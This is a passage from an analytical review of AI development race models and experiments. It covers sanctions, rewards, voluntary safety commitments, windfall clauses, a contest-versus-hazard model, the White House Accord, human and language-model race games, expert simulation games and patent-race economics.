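That rule came from outside the race, and the teams gave up nothing to enforce it. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, teams that are always SAFE do the enforcing themselves. A sanctioning team gives up some speed to slow down a rival that was UNSAFE in the last round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to work with it. A rewarding team gives up some speed to help a SAFE rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

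When a sanction costs both sides the same amount of speed, a stronger sanction works better. At s = 1.5 in a 100-step race, sanctioning teams are risk-dominant against UNSAFE ones above a disaster risk of 0.72 if each side loses 0.5 steps per round, and above 0.60 if each loses one step. If each loses 1.5 steps or more, the threshold is 0.33 and the dilemma zone is gone. (These figures use 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r is the number of rounds the race lasts. The published formula has 2Wr instead of 2W/r, which contradicts the step before it.)

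At a loss of 1.5, a sanction stops both teams, and neither ever finishes. A careful team that meets a careless one gives up very little by stopping, because it has already lost the prize. Two careful teams never sanction each other. In ordinary cooperation games, by contrast, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the offender. This result for AI races depends on each race having only two teams. With three, a team that halted itself to halt a rival would hand the prize to the remaining team.

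Sanctions do harm when the disaster risk is low and they slow the offender a lot but the sanctioning team only a little. Suppose the risk is 0.2, and a sanction slows the sanctioning team by 0.3 steps per round and the offender by one step. After the first round, the sanctioning team moves at 0.7 steps per round and the UNSAFE team at 0.5. The sanctioning team wins after about 142 rounds and earns 1.4 per round, in units of B/(2W). UNSAFE teams racing each other earn 1.2, so they copy the sanctioning team. Once every team has switched, each earns 1 instead of 1.2.

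Sanctioning spreads in this model because it helps teams win races, and it would spread even if being UNSAFE carried no risk. The researchers mention that teams could also slow each other down for bad reasons, such as through cyberattacks, but they model only sanctions by SAFE teams against UNSAFE ones. Even sanctions that burden the sanctioning team only slightly do not eliminate UNSAFE behaviour permanently. SAFE teams that never sanction do equally well while everyone is SAFE, so their number can drift upwards until UNSAFE teams can exploit them again.

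Rewards have a different weakness. A SAFE team that accepts rewards and never gives any always does better than one that gives them, so rewarding teams stay rare. They can still help, because a population of rewarding teams resists UNSAFE ones above a risk of

1 − (1 + effect − cost)/(3s),

where the effect is the speed a reward adds to the rival and the cost is the speed its giver loses. With an effect of 3, a cost of 1.5 and s at 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. The population then tends to move from UNSAFE to rewarding teams, from those to SAFE teams that only accept rewards, and eventually back to UNSAFE. In the dilemma zone, the simulations showed less UNSAFE behaviour under rewards than under sanctions only when rewards were expensive to give and had a much larger effect than their cost.

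Rewards didn't reduce UNSAFE behaviour at low risk, so the paper recommends them when the level of risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is known to be high. This advice is weaker than it sounds, because the teams that give rewards soon disappear, which makes rewards harmless at low risk but also less effective in most of the dilemma zone. A public body that paid for the rewards wouldn't disappear, so it might be more effective than the teams, but the simulations don't cover that case.

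### Promises that a team can refuse to make

A regulator could avoid the harm at low risk by sanctioning only in dangerous races, but it would need to know s and p_r in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for an arrangement that works without this knowledge. Before the race, each team may promise to be SAFE throughout. The promise takes effect only if the rival makes it too, and only a team that breaks it faces a sanction. Teams can follow five strategies:

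- Promise, keep the promise and sanction a rival that breaks it. If there is no agreement, be UNSAFE.
- Do the same, but leave the sanctioning to others.
- Promise, and be UNSAFE anyway.
- Refuse to promise, and be UNSAFE openly.
- Refuse to promise, and be SAFE.

This helps because it removes the risk of being the only SAFE team, which is the risk that caused the dilemma. Two teams that use the first strategy are both SAFE and get 1 each. If one of them meets an openly UNSAFE team, there is no agreement, so both are UNSAFE and each gets s(1 − p_r), the same as two openly UNSAFE teams would get. Apart from a small cost of committing, the first strategy does better than being openly UNSAFE whenever 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), which is also the condition for the teams to be better off all SAFE.

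In the simulations, openly UNSAFE teams prevailed at low risk, teams with the first strategy in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and SAFE teams that made no promise above that. With the strong sanction from the earlier example, which set the sanctioning team back only a little, the option to refuse removed the harm at low risk. With a sanction that set both sides back one step, UNSAFE behaviour in the dilemma zone was rarer than under sanctions alone. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the sanctions, though a weaker sanction was less effective in the dilemma zone.

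Without sanctions, a team that kept an agreement to act SAFE would be as exposed to a cheat as any SAFE team is to an UNSAFE one. Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive when sanctions were inefficient, and they suggest enforcing the agreements with ordinary legal contracts.

The paper describes the outcomes as socially beneficial throughout the short race, but again it counts only the teams. Two teams will promise to be SAFE only when doing so benefits them, which is above a risk of 0.33. If a disaster would also do great harm to outsiders, SAFE is better for society at much lower risks. At those lower risks, a voluntary agreement leaves outsiders exposed, and a compulsory rule could do better. The model also has only two teams in each race. If an agreement among ten companies needed all ten signatures, one refusal would make everybody UNSAFE.

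### Giving the prize away

An agreement can also change what the winner gets. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to the one-shot model, in which teams with higher enmity e choose less safety. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. A second number, q, measures how little the teams like the chosen causes. At q = 0, they value the donation as much as winning the money themselves, and at q = 1 it is no better to them than a disaster. The clause leaves the teams' choices the same as if enmity had fallen to

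e(1 − τ)/(1 − τq).

Two teams that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, face a disaster risk of 0.23. If they pledge half the prize to causes with q = 0.3, effective enmity falls to 0.29 and the risk to 0.14. If they pledge all of it, neither team gains by winning, so the leader has no reason to cut corners and the risk is zero.

Surprisingly, the teams may prefer this. Before they know who is ahead, each expects 0.58 without a clause and 1 − q under a full pledge, so they gain from signing whenever q is below 0.42. With five teams and e = 1, the race is so dangerous that each expects only 0.07 without a clause, so they gain from signing whenever q is below 0.93. The incentive to join is therefore strongest when the baseline is worst. Bova and colleagues make the clause binding only once every team has joined, so that teams don't wait for others to sign.

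They also argue that teams wouldn't want to leave the clause after learning who is ahead, because there is usually still some clause that the leader would accept. But that may not be the clause it signed. In the two-team example with q = 0.3, a full pledge gives the leader 0.7, so it would rather have no clause if its safety level without one is above 0.7, which happens in 68% of races. With five teams and e = 1, it happens in only 12%, since a leader is seldom so far ahead. At least in the safer races, a full pledge would need a court that could hold a very rich winner to it. A smaller pledge, agreed once the capabilities are known, can give full safety and leave the leader better off, unless the leader was going to be fully safe anyway.

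### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

A windfall clause weakens the contest for the prize, but laboratories also rush because each bears only part of the danger it creates, and the clause does not change that. The economist Li Gan tries to separate these two reasons for haste in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026.

Three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research and uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so in this calibration slower development is safer. The value of a month is how much one more month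 of delay lowers the cumulative hazard over the whole period.

One laboratory wins the prize, and each month of head start over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ is the contest sensitivity. At the fitted value of 0.075, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, so the leader is far from certain to win.

Each laboratory weighs one more month of delay against what the delay would cost it. Let N be the number of laboratories, r the monthly discount rate and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. Arriving a month later costs a laboratory r in discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N in worse odds. In return, it counts only 1/N of the fall in hazard, because the other laboratories get the rest. So it accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

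Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three laboratories, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, this hurdle is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that set one research share for all three, to maximise their joint payoff, would face a hurdle of only 0.25%. The whole hazard would count, and somebody would win the prize however late they all arrived. The table also shows what happens if only one of the two forces is at work. (The 37 months come from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

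| Forces at work | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and unpriced hazard (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Unpriced hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from racing to the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each laboratory is first made to count all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

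The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard it causes will accept three times as much hazard for any private gain, including better odds of winning. Removing either force therefore also weakens the other. The combined effect is attributed to whichever force is removed first, so no single percentage is the contest's true share.

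The baseline also affects which force is more worth removing. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second and 44% on average. Removing only the contest, for instance by sharing the prize whoever wins, would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe to about 10%. Charging laboratories in advance for the hazard they create would lower it to about 8%. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance, sharing the prize works far better, lowering the probability to 12%, compared with 33% when laboratories are charged for the hazard.

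According to Gan, ideal open source would remove both forces. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take the entire hazard into account because its research would advance a frontier they all share. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### What the calibration assumes

This model takes the 18 months as an input and does not predict it. The figure is a judgment about a scenario, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example includes two other judgments, a 75% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance under a regime of safety cases, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

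Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, and then chooses κ so that the model reproduces that share. Discounting and the unpriced hazard justify a hurdle of 0.75% a month, but the value of a month at that research share is 8.3%, so the contest has to account for the other 7.5 percentage points. The contest's contribution is therefore large partly because κ was fitted to the assumed share. Sales data, or evidence on how often an early arrival keeps its customers, would be needed to show whether a head start is worth that much.

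Some inputs strongly affect the results. Halving κ lowers the racing risk to 49% and lengthens takeoff to 29 months. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the assumed research share. The direction of the result is more robust, since removing the contest first closes at least 69% of the gap in every reported variation that still has a fitted contest and a risk of at least 25%.

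The 69-month figure also depends on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Under the common rule, the laboratories end the period with about 2,900 times as much computing power as they had at the start, and only because of this growth can a research share of 0.06% complete takeoff. Investors might not keep paying for that growth if progress nearly stopped. The common rule also leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what people outside the industry lose in a catastrophe. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, takeoff would last 30 months and the risk would still be 47%.

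### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and leaves room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."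 It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because the hurdle of 8.3% a month doesn't depend on audits. A laboratory that passes every audit still improves its odds by arriving early and still shares the added danger with its rivals. The result is similar in the evolutionary model when the prize is near, since detection has no effect unless it puts the prize at risk. Audits could change the speed of the race if laboratories that failed them had to stop work, but the accord doesn't require that.

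Audits could still make development safer. If they led every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because an extra month removes less danger when development is safer. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel roughly 26% to 34% of the benefit. The model cannot predict whether the accord's audits would lead to such safety spending.

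A reduction to 54% is a large gain for a policy that leaves speed alone, and slightly better than one laboratory could achieve by slowing down on its own. If one laboratory alone adopted the research share of 0.06%, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to that share wouldn't last in the model either, because each would gain by breaking it. A binding rule on research shares would avoid this problem, but enforcing it would require detecting secret research, and an agreement among competitors to limit research may also conflict with antitrust law.

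## Races played by people, language models and experts

The models so far assume that teams either work out their best move or copy whoever earns more. People may do neither, and Fernández Domingos and Han tested this by having participants play a race for money.

The Future of Life Institute funded the experiment through a different grant from the one behind the 2019 agenda. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project began in May 2023 and would also study how people respond to sanctions, rewards and safety agreements. The experiment that Fernández Domingos and Han reported in July 2026 includes none of these, so it tests the baseline.

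### The rules

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis uses 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test before the race began. Each player took the role of a company and raced one randomly chosen rival.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose SAFE or UNSAFE, with the same speeds and earnings as in the evolutionary model without detection. A player who chose SAFE moved 1 step and earned 1 against a SAFE rival or 0.6 against an UNSAFE one. A player who chose UNSAFE moved 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 against a SAFE rival or 2 against an UNSAFE one.

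The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A winner could still lose everything, including the money from earlier rounds. As in the evolutionary model, this risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had been UNSAFE, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not and kept the money from each round.

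The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows what players could expect to earn in a race of average length if neither ever changed strategy. The bottom row shows what people did.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both SAFE, each | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| SAFE against UNSAFE | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| UNSAFE against SAFE | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both UNSAFE, each | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| UNSAFE choices by people, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |

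At 10%, UNSAFE earns more whatever the rival does, and two UNSAFE players earn slightly more than two SAFE ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival. A player who has no idea what the rival will do does better with UNSAFE at 60%, earning 38 on average against 32 for SAFE. At 90%, that player does better with SAFE, because UNSAFE earns only about 9.

### Two failed predictions

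Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose SAFE more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk to predict UNSAFE choices. They measured this taste by asking each player to pick one of six gambles before the race.

Neither prediction held. People chose UNSAFE 56% of the time at both levels of risk, although a winner who chose it that often at the 90% level had about an even chance of losing everything. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the higher risk is unlikely to reduce UNSAFE choices by more than about seven percentage points. People's choice of gamble didn't predict their UNSAFE choices.

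*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the evolutionary model's predictions for players who reliably copy those who earn more. This version predicts that 99% of choices will be UNSAFE at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The people in the experiment showed no sign of that collapse between 60% and 90%, which counts against this version of the model.

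Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% risk condition only after seeing that people weren't behaving as the model predicted. Players chose UNSAFE more often at 10% than at 60% or 90%, but the differences were barely significant (p = 0.049 in both comparisons, after correction). The researchers also ran each risk level on different dates instead of assigning players at random, and South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The differences between risk levels are no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. People may have responded a little to the risk, or the groups may have differed in other ways.

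### The rival's last move and the gap between players

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. They used 2,888 choices from the second round onwards to estimate how the chance of an UNSAFE choice changed with both players' previous moves and the gap between the players.

In the fullest version of this analysis, the coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.61. Suppose two players are level, both were SAFE in the last round, and one of them has a 50% chance of being UNSAFE now. If the rival had been UNSAFE instead, that chance would be 65%. For a player who was UNSAFE in the last round, the same change in the rival's move would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

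Race position has a less consistent effect. The coefficient on a one-step lead is −0.296, but this applies only when both players were SAFE in the last round. The estimate changes by +0.466 if the player was UNSAFE, by +0.218 if the rival was, and by a further −0.183 if both were. Only the first of these adjustments is statistically significant. Adding them up gives the effect of a one-step lead in each situation:

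| Last round | Effect of a one-step lead | A player with a 50% chance of UNSAFE when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both SAFE | −0.30 | 43% |
| Player SAFE, rival UNSAFE | −0.08 | 48% |
| Player UNSAFE, rival SAFE | +0.17 | 54% |
| Both UNSAFE | +0.21 | 55% |

Players who had just chosen SAFE were more likely to switch to UNSAFE if they were behind, while those who had just chosen UNSAFE were, if anything, more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. When the researchers left out the adjustments, players who were ahead chose UNSAFE slightly more often overall. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, therefore describes only some of the situations in its data.

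The result is mixed partly because players get ahead by playing UNSAFE. To lead by one step, a player must have played two more UNSAFE rounds than the rival, so the leaders include many people who tend to play UNSAFE anyway. This hides any tendency of the same person to play UNSAFE less often when ahead.

A player who falls behind might also turn UNSAFE simply because of how the game pays out. UNSAFE earns 1.4 more per round whatever the rival does, and the loser can't suffer a setback. A player who is far behind can therefore take the extra money and face risk only by catching up. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the behaviour to a fear of falling behind, but players who understood these rules would do the same without any fear.

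The main estimate of the effect of the rival's last move, 0.61, is uncertain and probably too high. The analysis compares players at the same gap, and a player who has stayed level with a rival who often plays UNSAFE must have often played UNSAFE too. The rival's last move can therefore partly reflect the player's own habits. When the researchers allowed each pair its own general level of UNSAFE play, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed significance. Some response to the rival is still likely, because people often copy each other's last moves in other repeated games. The whole analysis accounts for only a small part of why people chose as they did.

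### Four strategies and a lot of noise

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built the four-strategy model described earlier. They included CAS, which starts UNSAFE and then copies the rival, because many people in the first sessions had played roughly this way.

With strong selection (β = 2), the model produces the sharp swing from 98% to 2% that people didn't show. The model fits the data best with β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of 5%, which means a player tries a random strategy in one update out of twenty. At this β, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 more, whereas at β = 2 the player would be almost certain to copy them.

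Noise alone would produce results fairly close to people's choices. If players picked one of the four strategies at random and ignored their earnings, half of their choices would be UNSAFE, because each strategy has a mirror image with SAFE and UNSAFE swapped. People chose UNSAFE 64%, 56% and 56% of the time, so the model has to account for differences of 14, 6 and 6 percentage points from chance. The fit is a calibration, because the model's settings were chosen after the results were known. Almost any model in which people are somewhat drawn to UNSAFE, and a bit less so when it is riskier, could match those averages equally well.

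The experiment also doesn't match the model's assumption that players copy each other after whole races. Each person played only one race and, besides their own result, saw only their rival's, so the experiment didn't test whether people would copy a more successful strategy. If they had played many races, they might have learned to avoid UNSAFE at a maximum risk of 90%.

The order of people's moves gives better support for the four strategies. Pham and colleagues sorted 341 players into four groups by their behaviour. One group, with 39% of the players, started cautiously, and another, with 50%, started aggressively and responded to the rival. These two groups look a little like the two copying strategies. Only 6% of players were in a group that mainly tried to catch up. However, the groups overlap a good deal, and a different method would have divided the players differently.

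### What the experiment couldn't vary

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as address individual risk. Their experiment can't establish this because it never varied the competition. Every player faced one rival, and the winner always took the whole prize. Measuring the effect of competition would have required a comparison group, such as people who played alone or pairs who shared the prize. People who chose UNSAFE 56% of the time against a rival might have chosen it nearly as often alone, since it paid more in every round.

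The experiment also leaves out harm to others. A setback affected only the player who suffered it, and a player who chose UNSAFE and lost did no damage. Many people are more careful with other people's money than with their own, and some are less careful, but this game could not reveal either tendency. The result therefore has little bearing on models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a disaster at one company ruins both.

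The participants were members of the public playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes. This matters a lot for the numerical results but less for testing the general mechanism, since the models include no psychology specific to AI executives. An executive with a board, lawyers and months to decide would probably choose less randomly, so the sharper form of the model could be more accurate for companies than for these players.

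### Older experiments with patent races

Economists have run laboratory races for much longer, usually over patents. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a model by Harris and Vickers in which two competitors invest over several stages and the first to finish gets the patent. In the model, the leader invests more than the follower, and the race comes close to a monopoly as the gap widens.

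Zizzo's players mostly didn't behave as the theory predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind, and a wider gap didn't bring the race close to a monopoly. Level players did invest more near the end, as predicted, but players in general invested more the further they had got. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

A newer experiment gave more support to a similar theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had each person play ten races and choose between no effort, low effort and high effort in every round. Players who were level made the most effort, leaders somewhat less and followers the least, and people came closer to the predicted equilibrium in the second half of each session. This suggests that practice could have changed the results of the AI race as well.

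Followers in these patent races made the least effort, whereas followers in the AI race who had been SAFE were more likely to speed up. These results are compatible, because effort in a patent race costs money that a follower will probably lose, while speed in the AI race earns money and only a winner is exposed to the danger. Whether a laggard gives up or gambles may depend on who stands to lose from hurrying, so an AI race model must represent this correctly to predict what laggards will do. The next section covers the record of real technology races, which offers some evidence from outside the laboratory.

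Kassab and Xie describe a 2018 experiment in which Aghion and colleagues varied the strength of competition, which the AI experiment did not do. Stronger competition made firms that were level invest more and firms that were behind invest less. A similar design with SAFE and UNSAFE choices would show whether competition itself makes people careless.

Kassab and Xie also mention a 2010 experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues, in which people responded less to the details of the game than the equilibrium predicted. A model that allowed for mistakes fitted their behaviour better. It is therefore reasonable to include noise in a model, but the noise is informative only if the model predicts which mistakes will be common. Such models assume that people make a mistake less often when they stand to lose more by it. Behaviour in the AI race is hard to explain this way, because people stood to lose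 far more by being UNSAFE at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, yet they made that mistake just as often.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers from the human experiment, reported what happened when seven language models played the same race. Three models came from Google, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each played against a copy of itself, with 20 players at each level of risk. Five of the models had these rates of UNSAFE choices:

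| Model | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models reacted to risk as the researchers had expected people to, while the two OpenAI models hardly reacted. Claude Sonnet 5 chose UNSAFE 22% of the time over the first five rounds. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose UNSAFE when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it nearly always chose SAFE at 60% risk too.

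This is close to ideal play for two copies of the same model. As the table of expected earnings shows, a pair earns most by being UNSAFE at 10% and SAFE at 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5 came closer to this than people did, and at 60% it also did better than the evolutionary model predicts, where the players get stuck in UNSAFE. But each copy faced a rival that makes decisions exactly as it does, so the result may not carry over to a race against a different model.

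GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54% over the first five rounds, close to the human average of 56%. Pham and colleagues warn against reading much into such a match. Among people, the rival's last move was the best predictor of an UNSAFE choice, while no single factor strongly predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices, and it responded little to its rival. Similar averages can therefore have different causes, and an incentive that works through imitation would affect only the people.

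The study's title refers to its finding that people varied much more than any one model did. A computer sorted the first five rounds of 760 players into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 players showed only two. The difference is less surprising than it sounds, because the human group was 340 different people, while the 60 players of each model were repeated runs of one system with the same instructions. A fairer comparison for each model would be one person who played 60 times.

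### Does the model understand the game?

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a language model could follow the race. They wrote 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of play, and asked them in several forms, which gave 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
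| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A player with these scores knows the rules but loses track of the race. Its moves could still be plausible, and an observer who saw only the moves might mistake them for a strategy. The check is useful, and the human experiment's comprehension test served a similar purpose.

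However, the researchers put the questions only to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that was already old by 2026 and wasn't among the seven that played. Its failures therefore don't show whether the seven understood the race, and Claude Opus 5's clean response to the risk suggests that at least one of them did. Pham and colleagues treat the check as a condition for interpreting behaviour, but by that standard nobody has yet shown that the other results should be interpreted as strategic.

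The small model was also sensitive to wording. In one story about technology, it never played UNSAFE at any level of risk, but in other stories with identical rules it did so up to about a third of the time. The researchers then replaced the words for SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant SAFE, but none did when Q meant SAFE. Swapping the letters wouldn't affect a player who understood the game, and in this test the model again failed most of the questions about the state of play.

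Telling a model what kind of executive ran its company had larger effects. Pham and colleagues used six descriptions, from very cautious to very daring. Switching from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of UNSAFE choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model, with a rise of 82 points for Claude Opus 5. Someone using language models to forecast a race could therefore get almost any answer by changing one sentence of the instructions. Among people, a measured taste for risk made practically no difference.

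The study has less evidence on the number of competitors, because only the two OpenAI models, both small, played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of players, although the evolutionary model predicts that more teams make SAFE harder to sustain.

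These races test that prediction only weakly, because the payoff from SAFE changed with group size. The players shared a fixed income of 4 per round, and SAFE cost each of them 1. If all of them played SAFE, each gained 0.33 per round in a group of three, broke even in a group of four and lost 0.2 in a group of five. The comparison also rests on only ten races for each model at each combination of risk and group size, and has no matching two-player races. At most, it can rule out a large, uniform effect of group size on these two models.

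Position in the race mattered for one model, GPT-5-nano. With no description of an executive, it chose UNSAFE 20% of the time when it led or shared the lead and 33% when it was last. With the most daring descriptions, it chose UNSAFE more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, like the mixed result for people, occurs because players who choose UNSAFE tend to end up in front.

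### Forty-three games with experts

Players of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, can make almost any move, whereas a laboratory race allows two. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. The journal *Futures* published the article in 2025.

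The game has four teams, usually the governments of the United States and China and one technology company from each country. Most games had 8 to 12 players. In each turn, which stands for about two years, a team divides its research effort among lines of AI development and chooses up to two policy actions, open or secret, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a recruitment drive. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The technology leads towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

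The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and 39 games had at least some players working or training in these fields.

Across the games, the companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They stressed safety to governments but put most of their own effort into capabilities, and turned to safety only near the end. Spying and the theft of AI models were among the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. There were few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, and at least one party usually cheated.

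In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the choice to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks and some worked on them professionally.

All of this comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the article. Each listed answers to three broad questions, and they then grouped the answers in a session led by a fourth author, who hadn't run any games. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The article gives almost no counts, so "common" and "often" are their impressions. They talked to each other about their games throughout the four years, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They acknowledge these limits, and also that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

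The rules of the game did some of the pushing:

| Pattern in the games | Rule or decision that favours it |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | The designers had companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Parties cheat on agreements | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it wants to cheat |
| American policy changes abruptly | A roll of the dice decides a US election every two turns |
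| Progress outruns preparation | The designers made AI advance faster than they themselves expected |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that AI race games went better when states cooperated and when players paused before reaching the most advanced AI. But the facilitator and the dice determined whether a system was safe, under rules the designers had written, so the games can show that players sometimes choose to pause but not that pausing works.

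The refusal to wait is better evidence, because no rule forced the players to make that choice. But it could also come from the game's design, since a team that waits in the final turn has no later turn in which to win, and nobody suffers if the imaginary world ends badly. The laboratory race avoided the first problem by ending at random. Expert games could do the same, and facilitators could also run some with a single company to see whether a team without a rival would wait.

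The Chinese government came across as more consistent about safety than the American one. This is weak evidence about China, because most of the players came from Europe and the United States. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles and that a confident performance isn't necessarily accurate.

The games are most useful for showing which moves the mathematical models leave out. In most of those models, a team can lose its lead only if a rival develops faster, but in the games a rival could steal it in one turn. Most of the models also end with exactly one winner, or a tie between teams that moved equally fast. In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI in the same final turn, and one unsafe system among them was enough for a bad ending. A losing team could also attack instead of choosing between SAFE and UNSAFE. If theft and sabotage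 are realistic, a baseline without them could overstate how much a company gains by cutting corners to get ahead, and miss the danger it creates by taking the lead.

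## Past technology races and prediction contests as tests

Economists tested race models on real competitors long before anyone applied them to AI. The early models described patent races. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm's research spending buys it a constant chance of success per year, and its chance of winning is its rate of success divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. A firm's past work doesn't affect its current chances, so no firm can pull ahead before one wins. If a third equal firm joins a race between two, each rival's chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The newcomer ignores that loss when deciding whether to join, so too many firms may enter.

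In later models, firms build up progress and can see each other's progress. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), which Zizzo tested in the laboratory, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) reaches the same result for a two-stage race. All these models are about effort, and none has a variable for safety.

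### Drugs and disk drives

The first company to patent a drug can shut out its rivals, so drug discovery should be a good place to find racing. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, used internal data on individual research programmes from ten major pharmaceutical firms. If a scientific advance makes a disease easier to treat, every company may invest in treatments for it, even if it ignores its rivals. After accounting for such shared opportunities, Cockburn and Henderson found that investment was only weakly correlated across firms.

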